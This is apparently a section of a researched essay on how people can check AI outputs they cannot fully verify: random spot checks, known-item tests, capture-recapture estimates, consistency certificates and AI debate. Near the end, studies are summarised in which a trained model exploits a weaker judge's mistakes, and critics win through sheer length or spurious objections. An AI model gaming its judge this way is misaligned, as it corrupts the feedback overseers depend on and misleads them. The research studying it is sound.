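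In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examines 41 such policies and argues that people are often unable to perform the oversight these policies assign them. They cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong, and they may override it when it is right. He also argues that the policies do harm, because officials can point to the human overseer to justify using a flawed algorithm. Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the agency's case before it goes ahead.

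The overseer may also take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term *moral crumple zone* in work published in 2019. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for a failure the operator had little power to prevent, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots suddenly had to take over. Many accounts focused on the pilots' mistakes and paid less attention to how automation had shaped their skills and situation.

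A health worker who cannot tell whether a dose is right could easily end up in the same position. If the rules require her to verify the chatbot's advice, an investigator may conclude that she failed to do her job, although nobody gave her the means to check the advice.

There is still a reasonable case for duties to oversee. An overseer who is less accurate than the system on ordinary cases can still notice that it has stopped working, received the wrong patient's records, or been given a case outside its intended use. People affected by a decision may also need someone who can hear their objections and has the power to change it. A duty can also force an organisation to provide staff, time and training that it would otherwise skimp on. Green's argument is strongest when the only purpose of oversight is to catch individual errors.

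It is less clear that making people feel responsible will make them check. In Matschak and colleagues' experiment, people who considered the AI more responsible for the outcome gave up right answers more often, which suggests that making people clearly responsible might help. But in a study of hiring decisions cited by Romeo and Conti, emphasising people's responsibility did not significantly increase how thoroughly they checked the AI's recommendations, whereas telling them about possible AI errors did. Those who checked more thoroughly made more accurate decisions.

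### Rules for authors

Academic publishers have mostly made authors responsible for whatever an AI system contributes to a paper. A policy that arXiv announced in 2023 makes everyone who signs a paper fully responsible for its contents, however they were produced, and requires authors to report significant use of text-generating AI. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, tells authors to disclose their use of AI, review its output carefully, and make sure quoted material has full citations. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of LLMs for its 2026 meeting and warned that it could reject papers that broke its rules without reviewing them.

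This duty is easier to defend than many duties to oversee, at least for fabricated references, because an author can check whether a reference exists even if she knows little about the subject. Checking whether a paper supports her sentence takes longer, but she chose to cite it and can leave it out if she can't read or understand it.

The rules may have little effect if nobody enforces them. Authors were already responsible for their references before LLMs, yet many of those surveyed by Xu and colleagues admitted copying entries without checking them. Readers also can't tell from a disclosure whether the author checked anything, because someone who opened every paper can make the same statement about using an LLM as someone who opened none.

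### Disclaimers in court

AI companies have tried to place a similar responsibility on their users. Marai and colleagues describe a 2026 case in which a German court held Google directly liable for false statements in its AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries shown with search results. The court rejected the defence that users already knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. It found that nothing had indicated to the reader that the content might be unreliable.

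The ruling rejects an argument based on what users supposedly know. It doesn't settle whether a clear warning next to the false statement would have protected Google, and courts in other countries may decide differently. A warning that satisfied a court could still do little for readers. The general warning in Vicente and Matute's third experiment barely reduced errors while the AI was on, even though participants could have found each mistake by looking at the picture. To check an AI Overview, many readers would have to find and understand other sources. If they can't, a disclaimer mainly helps the company blame them for believing it.

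## Checks that do not require redoing the work

People can often test part of an answer they could not have produced themselves. A student who is given a reading list on sleep research but knows little about the field can look up whether a cited trial exists, ask an expert which papers a good list must include, or compare the list with one from another source. These checks are easier than judging whether the whole list is good, which she cannot do, so each will miss some kinds of mistake.

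### Random spot checks

Suppose the student has an AI review with several hundred claims and enough time to check 30. She picks 30 at random, compares each with its source and finds no errors. The rest of the review could still contain errors. If 5% of all the claims were wrong, she would have a 21% chance of drawing 30 correct ones (0.95 to the power of 30). If 10% were wrong, the chance would be about 4%.

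Statisticians usually set the limit at the error rate that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. For an error rate *p* and a sample of *n* claims, this means solving:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

With 30 claims, *p* is 9.5%, so she can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 10%, but not that it is below 5%. Dividing three by the number of claims checked gives a good approximation of *p*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

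| Random claims checked, all correct | The error rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |

If she finds one error among the 30, the limit rises to about 15%. The limit is lower if she checks a large part of a short review. For example, if the review has only 60 claims and the 30 she checks at random are all correct, she can be equally confident that no more than four of the other 30 are wrong.

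The sample has to be random. If paywalls block eight of her 30 sources and she substitutes eight free ones, her result applies only to claims with free sources. She can also check claims that look suspicious, perhaps using a signal like the traffic light in the physicians' trial, but she should count those separately.

The limit also covers only the errors she would recognise. Almost anyone can check whether a number matches its source, but recognising an overstated conclusion takes more knowledge. If she would notice only half of the errors, 30 apparently correct claims are compatible with an error rate of about 19%. The calculation also gives a misspelt name the same weight as a wrong dose. Sampling the claims in a review cannot reveal papers that the review left out.

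People who use the same tool can share the checking. If ten students each check 30 random claims and nobody finds an error, the upper limit on the tool's error rate is about 1%, provided they ask similar questions and the developer doesn't change the tool in the meantime.

### Known-item tests

The student can test for missing papers by asking her supervisor to name five that any good list on the topic must include, then checking whether the tool's list has them. This takes the supervisor a few minutes. If she has no supervisor, she could take the five from a recent textbook or syllabus.

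The check is stricter when the expert names more papers. The best tool in the Spanish plume test found 12 of the 18 articles that discussed the subject in depth. If an expert had named one of the 18 at random, there would have been a 67% chance that the tool had found it. If the expert had named five, there would have been only a 9% chance that the tool had found them all.

However, experts asked for essential papers will probably name famous ones rather than a random sample, and AI tools tend to find famous papers anyway. Missing one is a clear fault, but a list that includes all five may still omit most of the less well-known work. The student can make the test harder by asking for a recent criticism of the main theory, a failed attempt to repeat a well-known result, or a good paper from a small journal.

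She should also withhold the five titles from the tool until it has produced its list. If one of those papers is missing, she can ask the tool to add it, but that fixes only one gap. She needs new test papers to find out whether the new list is better overall.

Sometimes the user's own question contains a term she can check for. In *VArify*, Lee, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied a chatbot that answers questions about food using a database drawn from over 155,000 scientific papers. In one example, a user asked why spinach is good for gout. A table next to the answer listed the terms the system had looked up, which included gout but not spinach. A user who knows nothing about nutrition could notice this, but she would have to think to check for missing terms.

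Lee and colleagues then watched six people with food-science experience use an improved version that let them trace an answer to its evidence. Participants used their own knowledge to recognise that the database was incomplete, but they could not verify information that they didn't know and the system hadn't retrieved. A known-item test helps by adding an expert's knowledge to the user's.

### Two independent lists

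A second list can help the student estimate how many papers she has not seen. Biologists use a similar method, called *capture–recapture*, to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch some more and see how many are marked.

Suppose a librarian's list has 40 relevant papers, an AI tool's list has 50, and 20 papers are on both. The tool found 20 of the librarian's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all relevant papers. If its 50 papers are half of the total, the total is 100:

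estimated total = 40 × 50 / 20 = 100

The two lists contain 70 different papers (40 + 50 − 20), so about 30 are missing from both. The student can estimate this without being able to name any of them. Chance alone could easily move the estimate by 20 in either direction.

The method assumes that being on one list doesn't make a paper more likely to be on the other. This assumption fails if both lists favour famous papers. Suppose the lists share 32 papers instead of 20. The estimated total falls to about 63 (40 × 50 / 32), and the student has seen 58 different papers, so she seems to have missed only about five. She might stop looking, even though the true total could still be 100.

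For example, 40 of the 100 relevant papers might be famous and 60 obscure. The librarian's list has 33 famous papers and seven obscure ones, and the tool's has 37 and 13. Even if neither list influenced the other, they would share about 30 or 31 famous papers (33 × 37 / 40) and one or two obscure ones (7 × 13 / 60), or about 32 in all. The student could apply the formula to famous and obscure papers separately, which removes the bias in principle. But her estimate of the number of obscure papers would be 91 if the lists shared one and about 46 if they shared two, so it would be too imprecise to tell her much.

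Other mistakes make the estimate too high. If ten of the tool's 50 papers are irrelevant, the estimate should be 80 rather than 100, so somebody has to judge relevance, at least from the abstracts. Asking the tool for papers that are not on the first list also makes the method useless, because it removes the overlap the estimate depends on.

The method works best with lists that are likely to have different gaps, such as an AI tool's list and the bibliography of a specialist's book. Two AI tools may be unable to open the same journals, as happened in the Spanish plume test. Agreement between models helps filter out invented references, but here it can make an incomplete search look nearly complete. Since most lists share some preference for well-known work, the student should usually treat the estimate as a minimum.

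### Whether a recommendation stays the same

Some checks compare a recommendation with a source, an expert's choice or a second list. Many recommendations can't be checked this way because no answer is known to be correct. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose checking whether an LLM gives the same recommendation when the question changes slightly. They define *epistemic warrant* as the range of situations in which a recommendation has support. This range can't be observed directly, so they estimate it with a series of tests they call a *reliance certificate*.

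The certificate covers choices between two options. Suppose someone asks whether a laptop or a tablet is better for college students, and the model recommends a laptop. The tests have four tiers:

| Tier | Test | Example | Category if the recommendation changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 | Repeat the question | The same words in a new conversation | No Warrant |
| T1 | Reword it without changing the decision | Mention the tablet first, or ask which is worse | No Warrant |
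| T2 | Make it narrower | Engineering students | Conditional Warrant |
| T3 | Make it broader, or ask about a related case | High-school students | Basic Warrant |

The lowest tier at which the recommendation changes determines the category. A recommendation that never changes receives Strong Warrant. (If the question asks which is worse, the model should of course name the tablet.)

The categories are meant to help the user decide what to do next. If a recommendation has No Warrant, she has little basis for following it. If it has Conditional Warrant, she should find out which narrower case applies to her, since the advice for engineering students may differ from the advice for other students. If it has Basic Warrant, she can apply it to college students but should not extend it to her younger brother.

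In the main tests, Vardi and Sedoc asked each question ten times, along with an average of about four rewordings, eight narrower versions and eight broader or related ones, all written by another LLM. A model failed a tier if its answer changed even once. This is strict, because a model that gives the same answer 95% of the time would still fail T0, the tier of repeated questions, in 40% of cases. But ten identical answers are only weak evidence of stability. By the arithmetic of spot checks, the model might still change its answer up to 26% of the time.

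They tested seven models on 100 questions about everyday and professional decisions. The number of recommendations with No Warrant ranged from 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol to 81 for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model. To find out whether the categories mean anything, they made several comparisons:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
| Did people see the intended relationship between the original and changed questions? | A majority did for 23 of 24 sampled pairs |
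| Did people agree more on questions where the model's recommendation had stronger warrant? | Yes for six of seven models (correlations of 0.37 to 0.59), but not clearly for Llama 3.1 8B (0.15) |
| Did the certificate match categories that experts had set or checked in advance for 40 other questions? | 30% to 60% exact matches, depending on the model, when chance would give 25% |

The certificate also differed from the models' own stated confidence. One question asked whether it is better for a musician to sell 100 tickets for a 100-seat venue or 750 for a 1,000-seat venue. Two models gave their confidence as 100%, but both changed their answers when the researchers repeated or reworded the question. Asking the models how sure they were would not have revealed this.

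These results support the certificate as a measure of stability, but the evidence is stronger for some tiers than for others. It is weakest for the difference between Basic and Strong Warrant, because T3 added little to the prediction of how much people agreed and its contribution was not statistically significant for any model. Agreement among people is also an imperfect standard. Participants split about 14 to 8 on whether coal or solar has the greater environmental impact per unit of energy, a question with a fairly clear answer.

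A recommendation can stay the same under every test and still be wrong. If a model learned a mistake from its training text, it may repeat it however someone words the question. For example, a model trained on the papers that wrongly call the Spanish plume moist might call it moist every time. Vardi and Sedoc note that a "stubborn" model could earn Strong Warrant for everything. They suggest first testing each model on varied questions to see whether it gives nearly all of them the same category.

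Some evidence suggests that stable recommendations tend to be good. Experts had named the better option in 30 of the 40 questions, and on those 30, every model recommendation that received more than No Warrant agreed with the experts. But the experts had a clear preference on these questions, so stable mistakes may have been rare to begin with.

An unstable recommendation is not necessarily wrong, since a model may reasonably choose either of two options that are about equally good. The result also depends on the model. When asked whether labour costs or schedule delays matter more in estimating a project's cost, GPT-5.4-mini gave an answer that received Strong Warrant, while GPT-5.6 Sol's received No Warrant. A student choosing between two thesis topics could do a rough version of the test by asking in several new conversations and reversing the order of the topics. If the answer changes,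 she has reason to give it little weight.

### Two advisers on opposite sides

Goldman's novice can watch two experts answer each other's objections, but someone who asks one chatbot hears only one side. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed a method called *debate*, in which two AI systems argue for opposite answers before a judge who knows less than they do. The researchers hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, so that the judge could pick the right side without being able to work out the answer.

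*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported an early success. The researchers used questions about science-fiction stories, and each question had one right and one wrong answer. Two LLMs that could read the story argued for opposite answers over three rounds. The judge could not see the story, but a tool marked which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Other judges questioned a single LLM adviser, which the researchers assigned to defend the right answer half the time and the wrong one the other half.

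| Judge | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the LLM judges more accurate, while more persuasive single advisers made them less accurate. Letting human judges question the debaters brought no further improvement. The result depends heavily on the verified quotations. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater on the wrong side could invent a different story and the judge could not detect it.

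Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic. All the judges were LLMs, and in most tasks they had the same information as the debaters. Debate again beat a single adviser that was wrong half the time. But when nothing was hidden from them, the weaker judges did little or no better with debate than alone, and the weakest did worse. When a text was hidden from them, most judges did better with a debate than without one, but best when they could read the text themselves.

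A real adviser would normally defend the answer it thinks is right, so the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases where the adviser argued for its own answer. These answers were right 71% to 88% of the time, depending on the task. Judges found an adviser arguing alone about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. When it faced an opponent, they rejected many more of its wrong answers, but also somewhat more of its right ones.

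#### Debates with human judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical beliefs about COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it before and after hearing from AI advisers. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% when advisers debated, but fell slightly from 61.4% to 60.0% with a single adviser that was wrong about half of the time. Participants gave up a correct answer in about half of the sessions in which a single adviser argued against it.

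The comparison favours debate because the single adviser was wrong half of the time, and few people would consult such an adviser. The paper's breakdown implies that people with a single adviser were right in about 84% of sessions when the adviser defended the truth and 37% when it did not. If they behaved the same way with an adviser that was right 90% of the time, their accuracy would be about 79%, higher than the 70% they reached with a debate. The two methods would be equally accurate if the adviser were right about 70% of the time. This rough estimate suggests that debate is most useful when people don't know whether the adviser is any good, or have reason to think it is weak on the question at hand.

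*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study with human judges. It involved 507 people and ten scientific and technological subjects that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The debaters had no hidden text to quote. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a single adviser's arguments.

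After reading a debate, people were still wrong in more than four cases out of ten, compared with five out of ten for guessing. The debate group started ten points lower than the single-adviser group and finished nine points higher, but with roughly 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the final difference could easily be due to chance. The evidence that debate improved on people's first answers is therefore better than the evidence that it worked better than a single adviser.

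Carro and colleagues also combined the participants' answers into group votes, which were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% afterwards. Talking in small groups after reading a debate did not improve people's accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%. Confidence was somewhat informative. Those at least 75% confident after reading a debate were right 74.0% of the time, compared with 61.3% for all debate readers.

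#### When debate fails

Someone short of time might ask another AI model to judge the debate, but in the same study the results varied by model. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that just missed statistical significance, and the accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested when a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's work. In each of five pairs of models, the stronger model solved a programming or logic problem, a critic said whether it agreed with the solution, and the weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. It helped where the critic was better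 than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to treat the critic's objections as evidence in themselves instead of checking them.

This explanation is tentative because it rests on only five pairs, but it agrees with Fok and Weld's theory about explanations. A judge can test an input that a critic says will make a program fail, whereas a critic's bare claim that the program is inefficient gives the judge one more opinion to weigh. Elasky and colleagues found that a single critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. A person could therefore ask a second system for one specific, testable objection and skip the rest of the debate.

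In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems by rewarding it when a weaker model, the judge, accepted its solutions. Without a critic, the judge became steadily worse at telling right solutions from wrong ones because the trained model learned to exploit its mistakes. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer and slightly raised the trained model's peak accuracy (from 72.6% to 74.7%), although critics can also learn to win unfairly.

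But in preliminary runs, the critic won almost every time by writing at great length, so the researchers had to limit its critiques to 150 words. In similar work by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to fool the judge with spurious objections. Length and confident objections seem to mislead AI judges much as they mislead people, and a debate between systems trained to win could make both problems worse.

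### Which check suits which obstacle

The four reasons for being unable to check call for different methods:

| Check | Lack of expertise | Lack of time | Lack of access | No ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random spot check | Helps if she can compare a claim with its source | Helps, since a sample is enough | Does not help if she cannot open the sources | Does not help |
| Known-item test | Helps, because an expert supplies the test | Takes minutes | Helps, because titles are enough | Helps only as far as the expert's choice is sound |
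| Two independent lists | Helps, but someone must judge relevance | Takes a second search | Titles and abstracts are usually enough | Estimates what is missing without a complete list |
| Consistency test | Helps, because it needs no knowledge of the subject | Quick if automated, otherwise some 30 questions | Helps, because it needs no sources | Made for this case, but cannot show that an answer is right |
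| Opposed advisers | Helps most when she can test what they say | Adds reading | Helps if a tool can verify their quotations | Largely untested, as these experiments used questions with known answers |

The table suggests more options than are available to a student who worries that her list is missing the paper that overturned half of the others. A known-item test will reveal the omission if the expert thinks to name that paper. A second list may include it, or at least suggest that many papers are missing. A spot check of the list she already has will never find it, however many papers she opens. A consistency test might produce the same incomplete list every time, and debaters will mention the paper only if one of them knows about it and has a reason to bring it up.
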